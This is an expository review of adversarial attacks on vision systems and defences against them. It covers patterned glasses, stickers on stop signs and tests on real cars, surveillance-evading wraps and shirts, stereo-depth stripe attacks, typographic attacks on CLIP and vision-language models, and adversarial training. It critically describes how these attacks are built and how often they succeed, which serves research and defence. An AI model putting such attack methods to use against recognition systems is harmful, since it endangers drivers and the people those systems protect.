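A camera captures less detail from farther away. A stop sign 40 feet away looks one eighth as wide as it does from 5 feet, so it covers one sixty-fourth as many pixels. Seen from 60 degrees to the side, it looks half as wide as from the front. Lighting changes the brightness of the whole pattern. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) points out that the attacker also cannot control what is behind the sign. This background changes as a car approaches.

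The usual way to make a printed pattern work under varied conditions is to average over many simulated conditions while computing it, as was done for the toaster patch. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) found in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that a wider range of conditions generally requires a stronger pattern, and the pattern is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range.

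### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues attacked face classifiers whose parameters they knew. Three of the researchers wore real glasses with printed patterns stuck to the frames. One network could recognise ten people and another 143, including the three wearers. The table shows how often each network failed to recognise the wearer, and how often a second pair of glasses made it name a randomly chosen target. The last column counts only answers above a confidence threshold, which a real access system might use to reject doubtful matches.

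| Wearer | People the network knew | Wearer not recognised | Target | Named as target | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| B | 10 | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| C | 10 | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

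Avoiding recognition was easy, but success at impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. The frames covered about 6% of the picture, but wearer C needed frames covering 10% against the smaller network.

The conditions were mild. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, and kept a neutral expression while moving their heads slightly. No photographs were taken with plain frames of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the first result comes from the pattern and how much from covering part of the face. Plain frames would be much less likely to make a network identify wearer A as John Malkovich in every photograph.

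Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, without access to its parameters. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each. But for this test they sent the service edited image files, not camera images of people wearing the glasses. The group later reported improved glasses in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018).

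### A turtle labelled "rifle"

Glasses in a portrait face the camera roughly head-on, but Athalye and colleagues wanted an object that a classifier would mislabel from any side. They kept the shape of a model turtle, computed new colours for its surface, and had it 3D-printed in colour. They did the same with a baseball. They had full access to the classifier, Inception v3 trained on ImageNet.

They took 100 photographs of each object from many sides:

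| Object | Target label | Labelled as target | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the target label. After "rifle", the classifier most often labelled the turtle "revolver", followed by "holster".

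Two objects are too few to give a general success rate. In simulations with ten objects and 20 target labels for each, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views on average, but the rate varied a lot between objects and targets. The simulations also used plain backgrounds and a narrow range of camera distances. The turtle shows that an attack can work despite changes in viewpoint and light, but the classifier was tested on close-up images of a single object.

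### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs because a car's camera captures them from constantly changing distances and angles. They built two sign classifiers, one trained on American signs and one mainly on German signs, and computed patterns to make each classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Some patterns were posters that covered the whole sign, and others were stickers meant to pass for graffiti or abstract art.

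They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They also filmed some of the signs with a smartphone on a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, and tested every tenth frame.

| Alteration | Classifier | Speed limit, 15 positions | Speed limit, video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | American | 66.7% | not given |
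| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the successes were narrow. From one position, the American classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" 37% and "Stop" 31%.

The more important limit is that the researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand, whereas a car would first need a detector to find the sign. With partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the abstract stickers made the American classifier output the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases and the German one in 60%.

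One response, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), states its objection in its title. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported, however, that an improved version of their method worked on a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the object, still warns that attacks on image files often fail in the physical world.

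### Thirty tests on four cars

An attack that works on a public detector may fail on a product whose design is secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently misled a commercial in-car system under real driving conditions, and describes this as the first physical attack of its kind. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 to find out how common such successes are. They presented their study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

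The cars recognise signs with a camera and show them to the driver. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks, which are meant to keep a real sign off the display. They rebuilt three published attacks, including a detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, because none of the original teams had released their code. They computed the stickers for two public detectors and drove each car towards the altered signs.

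One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which makes five combinations of car and sign. With three attacks and two public detectors, that gives 30 tests, each repeated three times.

The attacks succeeded in two of the 30 tests (6.67%). In both, the same car missed the stop sign on all three runs, but it still recognised every altered speed-limit sign. In the original papers, the three attacks had worked on unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its tests on the cars, although its makers had demonstrated it on an unnamed commercial vehicle.

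But the two percentages measure different things. The older papers mostly counted single video frames or short stretches of distance, while Wang and colleagues checked whether the car showed the sign when the driver needed it.

Their study is also small for a claim about products in general. They tested on sunny afternoons on the roof of a parking structure, at 5 miles per hour. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands and listed a fifth to keep the tested cars anonymous. Different models of one brand may not share a system, so "at least" is not justified.

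The announcement from UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, was more alarming than the paper. It describes low-cost attacks that hide signs from some autonomous vehicles and make others detect nonexistent signs. The team tested no false signs on the four cars, and 28 of its 30 attempts to hide a real sign failed.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is that the cars keep signs in memory. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four models still treated the sign as present after a minute. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds.

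With such a memory, one moment of recognition is enough for the car to show the sign. Suppose a sign is in view for m stretches of time, each long enough to store it, and an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability f. If the stretches are independent, then

chance of hiding a real sign = fᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

Remembering every sign it detects protects a car against attacks that hide signs but makes false signs more dangerous. If an attack succeeds independently in half of all frames (f = 50%), then over five frames (m = 5) it has about a 3% chance of hiding a real sign in every frame and about a 97% chance of making the car detect a false sign at least once.

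Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to reassess published attacks on public detectors. Even when the attacker had full access to the detector, a version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers hid the stop sign in only 56.8% of frames on average, and its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 6.6%. The stickers nearly always worked from 20 to 30 metres away, but only 10.0% of the time from 5 to 10 metres, where a car would have another chance to detect the sign.

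Another of the three attacks has one version that hides a real sign and one that makes a false sign appear. On detectors the attack had not been computed for, the estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating a false one. Creating a false sign therefore seems to be the more serious threat to a car that remembers signs it has detected, but these estimates were calculated from tests on public detectors.

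Memory of the sign does not explain the pattern among the four cars very well. The only car that the attacks fooled had such a memory. The car that had forgotten the sign after 20 seconds, the shortest gap tested, resisted all six attacks on it, though it may have a shorter memory. The simplest alternative is that the stickers did not transfer to the unknown models in most of the cars, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

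The slow driving may also have made the sign harder to hide than it would be at normal road speeds. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. If an attack works in 90% of one-second stretches, the formula gives about a 9% chance of hiding the sign at the lower speed and 68% at the higher one. The real effect is probably smaller because neighbouring stretches are not independent, but the 6.67% is still not a measure of the success rate at normal speeds.

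### A wrapped Toyota and a patterned shirt

Two demonstrations in 2026 tried to hide a car and a person from surveillance cameras. Both attacked detectors, and neither measured success as carefully as the traffic-sign study.

Bill Swearingen, who runs the noRecognition project, worked with the car channel Donut Media to cover a Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern. They drove it past a licence-plate camera made by Flock. The pattern was meant to stop the camera's software from detecting a vehicle, though the camera would still record the scene.

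Swearingen said in August, "We proved it was effective," according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Carscoops wrote in the headline of *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) that Flock's cameras "Couldn't Tell It Was A Car".

In September, a later report from Carscoops (2026) was much less favourable. The camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen's side said the camera saves no photograph when its confidence is below 75%, so the pattern had to push the confidence below that. The camera still detected the car when its body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference.

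Swearingen also says that, after about 31 million tests, his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detectors he has tried. The program that makes the patterns improves them by testing them against detection software, so success on those detectors is weak evidence that the patterns would work on a camera with different software. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that the project's Kickstarter campaign shows a patterned T-shirt, so he also has a commercial interest.

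The artist Simon Weckert made a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes for a similar purpose. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing in front of Weckert's own camera, which ran a version of YOLO, a widely used family of open-source detectors. A green box marked "PERSON" surrounded him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away.

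The shirt worked on that camera, at least for a few moments. But Koebler held it up instead of wearing it, and he doesn't mention trying an ordinary shirt the same way, so covering part of the body may have contributed to the effect.

Weckert designed the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a subway stop in Berlin. The police have not said which software those cameras use, and he does not claim the shirt will definitely work on them. He plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO, which suggests he doesn't expect the current one to keep working.

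### Stripes that change the distance

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a different weakness. Sara Rampazzi and colleagues attacked depth estimation with stereo cameras, which compare two pictures taken from slightly different positions. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, and the standard formula is

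distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 12 centimetres apart. A point that shifts 12 pixels between the two pictures is 10 metres away. To find the shift, the system has to match each point in one picture with the same point in the other. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a shift of 16 pixels may match just as well, so the system may put the object at 7.5 metres instead.

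The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle at a closed test site. The test system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The university's announcement doesn't include success rates.

An attacker can use a repeating pattern without searching for weaknesses in a particular network, which the turtle's colours required. Rampazzi points out that the same errors can occur without an attacker, for example in front of a striped fence. Her team developed software changes that recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance.

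### Harm outside research

None of these studies and news reports describes a confirmed case of someone using a printed or projected pattern to cause harm outside research or a demonstration. However, a real attack could be hard to recognise because it would look like an ordinary recognition error. A driver whose car fails to display a stop sign would have little reason to blame what looks like graffiti.

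## Written words as patches, and models trained on images and text

A note with a word on it can work as an adversarial patch, but only against a model that has learned to connect written words with objects. Models trained on both images and text have usually learned this connection.

### How CLIP labels a picture

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture I into a list of numbers f(I), and the other turns a piece of text T into a list g(T) of the same length. Training used pictures and captions from the internet, and adjusted both networks so that each picture's list would resemble the list for its own caption more than the lists for other captions. The measure of resemblance is the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1:

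s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a Granny Smith" and "a photo of an iPod". CLIP compares the image with every caption and picks the class whose caption is most similar. The user can therefore change the list of classes without retraining the model.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, one for apples and one for iPods. The apple caption is (1, 0), the iPod caption is (0, 1), and a photograph of an apple is (4, 1). The photograph's similarity is 0.97 to the apple caption and 0.24 to the iPod caption. If a note with the word "iPod" adds 5 to the second number, the photograph becomes (4, 6). The similarities change to 0.55 and 0.83, so the photograph now matches the iPod caption better, even though its apple number is still 4.

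Real similarities are much closer together, but a small difference can still give one label a probability near 1. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a constant, about 100 in the released models, before applying softmax, so a lead of 0.05 makes one label 148 times as probable as the other.

Written words probably affect these models so strongly because some web captions repeat the words visible in a picture, as Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*. If the caption of a shop photograph contains the shop's name, a network that recognises the name on the sign will match the photograph to its caption more easily.

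### The apple and the iPod

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model used text in pictures to classify them and suggested turning this into an attack. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) taped a note with the word "iPod" to an apple. According to the Alignment Newsletter, CLIP labelled the apple "Granny Smith" without the note and "iPod", with near certainty, with it. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack.

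*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* tests how often such attacks succeed by printing a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The classifier labeled a photograph of a chihuahua with "pizza" written over it eight times as a pizza with 83.7% confidence, and its confidence in "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. The table lists four of the paper's attacks.

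| Written text | Target label | Pixels changed | Labelled as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

"Meow" and the dollar signs work without naming the target. Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP's image network that respond to one subject in several forms. A "Spider-Man" unit, for example, responds to photographs and drawings of the costumed hero and to the written word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", so the dollar signs activate the same unit as the object does.

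Goh and colleagues describe their best results as competitive with Brown and colleagues' optimised patches, though on a different model. The areas are hard to compare because the percentages above count only the pixels of the letters, and eight scattered words spread over more of the picture than one sticker with the same number of pixels.

A written word confined to a small region fits the definition of an adversarial patch, but making one takes no optimisation. The attacker only has to guess that the model responds to text, and doesn't need its parameters or outputs. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* says the attack requires "no more technology than pen and paper". Large dark letters on light paper also survive printing and photography much better than finely tuned colours do. However, any passer-by can read the word and may guess its purpose.

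Optimised changes still work on CLIP, because its similarities are differentiable. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Fort pasted stickers with handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 pictures. With the correct names, CLIP's accuracy on 10,000 pictures rose from 87.37% to 100%, but faint noise could still easily change the labels it gave them. When Fort allowed the noise only inside the sticker, with the same limit on its strength, it often failed to change the label. True adversarial patches have no such limit, so this experiment didn't test one.

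### The same test on newer models

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) repeated the apple experiment with 1,162 photographs. Nine people placed handwritten notes beside everyday objects, using 206 different words and phrases. For comparison, the researchers made a second version of each photograph with the words painted over in the note's colour, so the two versions differ only in the writing. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

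| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, large transformer | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP, a similar model from Google | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

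The first three models compare pictures with captions. Across 99 models of this kind, the visible word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and larger notes lowered it more. The original CLIP models were unusually vulnerable, labeling most photographs with the written word instead of the object.

Training data made a large difference. One transformer design scored 88.7% after training on a large web collection, but 71.2% when the collection was first filtered to keep pictures that an OpenAI CLIP model matched closely with their captions. This filter probably favours pictures whose captions repeat the visible text.

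The other five models answer questions in words. All the LLaVA versions use the large CLIP transformer from the second row to process the picture, then pass the result to a language model. The transformer alone scored 33.9%, but LLaVA with the largest language model reached 84.9%. So the transformer must still pass on much information about the object, even when CLIP, comparing the picture with captions, picks the written word instead.

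Written words do affect closed models, though GPT-4o lost less than 3 points. These figures are only weak evidence about whether an optimised patch would transfer to those models, because such a patch may depend on details of the network it was computed for, while a written word exploits something that nearly every such model has learned.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026) tests newer open models. The researchers wrote the name of one object across a photograph of another, in letters large enough to fill most of the picture. For each of 1,680 such pictures, each model chose from 16 labels in answer to "Which option best describes the image?" Ten people answered the same question for each picture.

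| | Object | Written word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion parameters | 56.7% | 43.3% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither. Within each family, larger models chose the object far more often. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, chose it 29.4% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter version chose it 96.5% of the time. For InternVL3.5, the rate was 39.5% for the smallest version and 95.2% for the largest.

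### Mistake or reasonable answer

People chose the word in a third of Gavrikov and colleagues' pictures, but that doesn't mean they failed to see the object. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah made a similar point about the apple. CLIP had to complete a caption with one class name, and "an apple with a note saying iPod" was not among the choices, so Shah warned against saying that CLIP "thinks it is looking at an iPod". Gwern Branwen replied that more explicit captions had already solved the problem, and that these are attacks "only in the most generous interpretation possible". Fort also thinks a sticker with a class name should not count as a traditional adversarial attack.

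Results from the newer models support Shah's view. Gavrikov and colleagues searched for prompts to direct each model to either the object or the word. With the best prompts, the four models they examined most closely chose the object in 96.5% to 99.0% of pictures when asked for it, and the word in 98.5% to 99.6%. A simple linear classifier could also recover both almost perfectly from the models' internal representations. A model's default choice therefore depends largely on how it interprets the question.

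For the original CLIP, unclear captions can't be the full explanation. The success rates for "trash" and "meow" come from a linear classifier that Goh and colleagues trained on CLIP's image features, using ImageNet labels. The classifier used no captions but still labelled most pictures with "trash" written on them as waste containers, so the word had changed the features themselves. *Dyslexify* traces this effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry out self-attention, in the later half of CLIP's image network. These heads pass information about written text into the summary that CLIP uses to compute similarities.

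A clear question doesn't always help either. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) adapted the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as RED printed in blue. The study used ten colour words in ten inks, which gives 90 conflicting pictures and 10 matching ones. CLIP compared each picture with captions about the word ("The text says red") and, separately, with captions about the ink ("The text is written in red color").

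On the conflicting pictures, CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time but the ink colour only about 20% of the time. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same kind, identified the word 100% of the time and the ink colour 5% to 6% of the time. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into a meaningless word, CLIP's answer matched the ink colour in about 78% of cases, so it can recognise the colour when no colour word competes with it. They also found that CLIP's image features separate words more strongly than ink colours.

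That looks like a plain error, though it may come partly from how CLIP processes the caption. The caption "The text is written in red color" contains the word "red", and CLIP may match that word to the written RED in the image while giving little weight to the rest of the sentence.

Six models that answer in words also had trouble. When asked "What color is the word in this image?", LLaVA named only the ink colour in 54.4% of the conflicting pictures, InstructBLIP in 28.9% and Kosmos-2 in none. Teker and colleagues made this question ambiguous on purpose. But even when told to ignore the written word, Qwen2-VL named the ink colour only 31.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% when a shorter prompt asked only for it. With other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested.

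I think "perceptual error" is the wrong description in most of these cases, because the network usually has the information it needs but gives it too little weight. The mistake still matters to someone who relies on the answer. A household robot sent to fetch an apple has to bring the apple, whatever words are printed on a sticker, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies printed stickers in that setting.

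### What a prompt can change

If a prompt can make a model rely on the object in an image rather than a written word, it might also make the model rely on shape rather than texture. Gavrikov and colleagues report, from earlier work that includes some of their own, that models that answer in words have a higher shape bias than the image networks inside them. Prompts can shift this bias further, but only within limits.

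Their 2026 experiments suggest a reason. One set of pictures combined the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another. This resembles the conflict between shape and texture, but fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as fur or skin. People chose the object in the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0% of the time.

Prompts helped only modestly. With the best ones, the models chose the coarse structure between 56.5% and 67.5% of the time, depending on the model. A linear classifier recovered the two objects from the internal representations with at most 72% accuracy, compared with 96% or more for objects and written words. A prompt can't easily select information that the image network has not kept in a usable form.

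Gavrikov and colleagues then trained 32 extra inputs to the image network without changing the model's own parameters. With these inputs, two models chose coarse structure about 99% of the time. With other inputs, they chose fine detail 98.7% and 87.4% of the time. So the image network could be made to pass on either kind of information, even though a prompt was not enough.

### Silhouettes without colour or texture

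In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) removed all surface detail by turning pictures from six collections into white silhouettes on black, then asked 26 image-and-text models to name them. Their own collection consists of 1,160 Pokémon, cartoon creatures that often differ only in details such as horns or tails. For these, a model had to give the exact species and form.

| Model | Full colour | Silhouette |
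|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 13.4% | 3.1% |

The average accuracy of 16 open models fell from 41.4% to 6.2% on a selection of ImageNet classes. Baranwal and colleagues call the drop a "Texture Bias Cliff" and say that it is universal and occurs in larger models too.

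The paper's results are less uniform. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost no accuracy on the Pokémon, and the open models' average fell by only 0.9 points on a collection of thin objects. The claim about size is based on open models with 1 to 26 billion parameters, many of which could hardly name the Pokémon even in colour. LLaVA 1.5, for instance, started at 1.8%, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Besides texture, the silhouettes also lack colour, shading, background and every contour inside the outline. The researchers shrank each silhouette to at most 200 pixels on its longer side, which they acknowledge may have caused some errors. The results show that many models need more than an outline, but they can't show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from missing texture.

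## Defences that offer no proof

The evidence for a defence without a proof comes from attacking the defended classifier and measuring how often it still gives the right label. This accuracy is only an upper limit on accuracy under attack, because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. Many published defences have lost nearly all their accuracy under better attacks. Adversarial training has held up against faint noise but gives little protection against patches.

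### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training replaces the training photographs with attacked versions of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, give the standard formula, which for an L∞ limit is

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here f is the network with parameters θ, x is a photograph with the correct label y, δ is the perturbation, and L is the loss. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. Training alternates between them:

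1. Take a batch of labelled photographs.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and run a few steps of projected gradient descent, to find a perturbation of each photograph that makes the loss as large as possible.
3. Keep the perturbations fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed photographs, using the correct labels.
4. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations, since the network has changed.

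Adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, which lowers clean accuracy because those features help on ordinary photographs. Suppose one input leans towards the correct label by 0.01 on average, and the attacker can shift it by 4/255, or about 0.016. The input is useful on ordinary photographs, but under attack it leans towards the wrong label by 0.006, so training pushes its weight towards zero. An input that leans towards the correct label by 0.1 still does so by 0.084 under attack, so the network keeps using it.

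### The cost in computation and clean accuracy

Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with three attack steps takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times.

Training in two stages reduced the computation needed. The network first trains on pictures of 112 × 112 pixels with one attack step each, and then, for a much shorter time, on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with three. On a medium-sized vision transformer, the first stage alone gave 39.3% accuracy under a 20-step attack, and the second raised it to 52.5%. Training on full-size pictures throughout gave 54.5% but took about four times as much computation.

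*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much clean accuracy defended models lose. It compared each of the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a closely related design. The defended models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The worst was 20.5 points behind, and one was 0.4 points ahead. For several designs, Bunzel used the ordinary network's accuracy from its original training method. Newer methods do better, so the true loss may be somewhat higher.

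Adversarial training also makes models that compare pictures with captions, such as CLIP, less accurate on clean images. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), existing adversarially trained versions kept a clean accuracy of only 49% to 56% across a range of picture collections, while a new method, R-Adapt, kept 64% to 67%. R-Adapt's strongest version also had the best average accuracy under attack, 57.2%.

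### The best current results against faint noise

Most researchers now test defences against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The set, as described in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), contains two improved versions of projected gradient descent, one untargeted and one targeted, and a targeted attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search that needs no gradient. A defence succeeds on a photograph only if none of the four attacks changes its label.

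The table gives results on ImageNet with an L∞ limit of 4/255. An ordinary network scores close to zero in such tests.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L, a large transformer | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% |
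| ViT-g/14, a transformer with a billion parameters | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The first four rows come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). The fifth is the top ImageNet entry that Bunzel found on RobustBench in July 2026. MeanSparse is an extra operation that damps small variations in a trained network's features. The last row is Wang, Li and colleagues' largest model, which is not in the RobustBench ranking and seems to have the highest published score.

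Small differences in the table mean little because Reznik and colleagues tested on 1,000 photographs, which leaves a margin of error of about 3 points either way. On the 5,000 photographs that RobustBench uses, the same Swin-L scores 59.6%.

The jump to 71.0% came from scale. Wang, Li and colleagues trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web and used about 12 times as much computation as the previous record holder. The amount of data mattered as much as model size. Moving from a large transformer to a huge one raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points with the usual ImageNet photographs, but by 2.2 points with a collection ten times as big.

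Even this model's accuracy falls from 83.9% to 71.0% under attack, so the attack succeeds on about 15% of the photographs the model would otherwise label correctly. An attacker who can choose the photograph needs only one of them. But any wrong label counts as a success for AutoAttack, so some of these failures are minor errors.

A network that resists noise also doesn't necessarily sort pictures the way people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two adversarially trained networks gave conflicting labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network's labels matched people's choices about half the time, but the design almost guarantees this, because every choice matches exactly one of the two networks. Results from 17 other adversarially trained networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, are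 better evidence. Their labels matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Why this training leaves patches open

The inner maximum in adversarial training covers only the attacks the defender includes. With an L∞ limit of 4/255, the training attack changes each pixel by at most 4 levels, while a patch can change one by up to 255.

Wang, Li and colleagues' tests show that protection fades quickly outside the training limit. They also attacked their best model under an L1 limit, which caps the sum of all changes at 75 (with each value between 0 and 1) but lets the attacker concentrate them on a few pixels. Accuracy fell from 71.0% to 46.7%. A 50 × 50 patch that changes each of its 7,500 values by half the range has an L1 size of 3,750, fifty times that limit.

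In Kimhi and colleagues' experiment, a patch in random positions fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 almost as often as a normally trained one. PatchAttack's coloured rectangles also fooled a network that combined adversarial training with feature denoising.

The obvious remedy is to put patches into the inner maximum:

min over θ of Σ [ max over p and l of L(f(A(x, p, l); θ), y) ]

The attacker chooses the patch's content p and its location l, and A pastes the patch into the photograph. The location is the hard part because even a single square has tens of thousands of possible positions, too many to run a gradient attack at each one for every training photograph. The defender has to try a few positions and hope that what the network learns holds for the rest.

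Optimising the patch's content is also slow. Vax-a-Net (Gittings and colleagues, 2020) trains a second network to produce patches while the classifier learns to resist them, according to *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026). *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) criticises adversarial training because the defender must retrain the whole network whenever a new adversarial sample appears. This criticism is too harsh, since training on the worst-case patch is meant to prepare the network for patches that nobody has made yet. But a network trained on single square patches may well need retraining to resist patches made of several irregular pieces.

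CutMix is similar to this training but takes less compute because it doesn't generate attacks. It made ResNet-50 much more resistant to textured patches, but those patches had not been optimised pixel by pixel, so the result is only weak evidence that CutMix would help against stronger ones.

### Darkening the roughest parts of a picture

Many patch defences leave the classifier alone and clean the picture first. Early patches looked like dense, colourful noise, with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and *Local Gradients Smoothing* uses this to find them. "Gradient" here means the difference between neighbouring pixels, not the input gradient that attackers follow. The method works like this:

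1. Compute the gradient's size g at every pixel and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Divide the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels, and set g to zero in every block where its average is 0.1 or less.
3. Multiply every pixel by 1 − λg, treating negative results as zero.

At the strongest setting, λ = 2.3, a pixel with value 200 and g = 0.3 becomes 200 × 0.31 = 62. Any pixel with g above 0.43 turns black. Despite its name, the method darkens rough areas more than it smooths them.

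An older defence by Hayes, known as digital watermarking, looks for the patch in a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most affect the network's output. It then masks the densest cluster of those pixels. Naseer, Khan and Porikli compared this defence with their smoothing method on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using the network Inception v3. They used the attack that Karmon and colleagues had designed for small patches away from the object.

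| Defence | No attack | 42 × 42 patch (2%) | 60 × 60 patch (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.8% | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| Median filter, which evens out small details | 70.6% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 70.0% | 45.0% | 22.0% |

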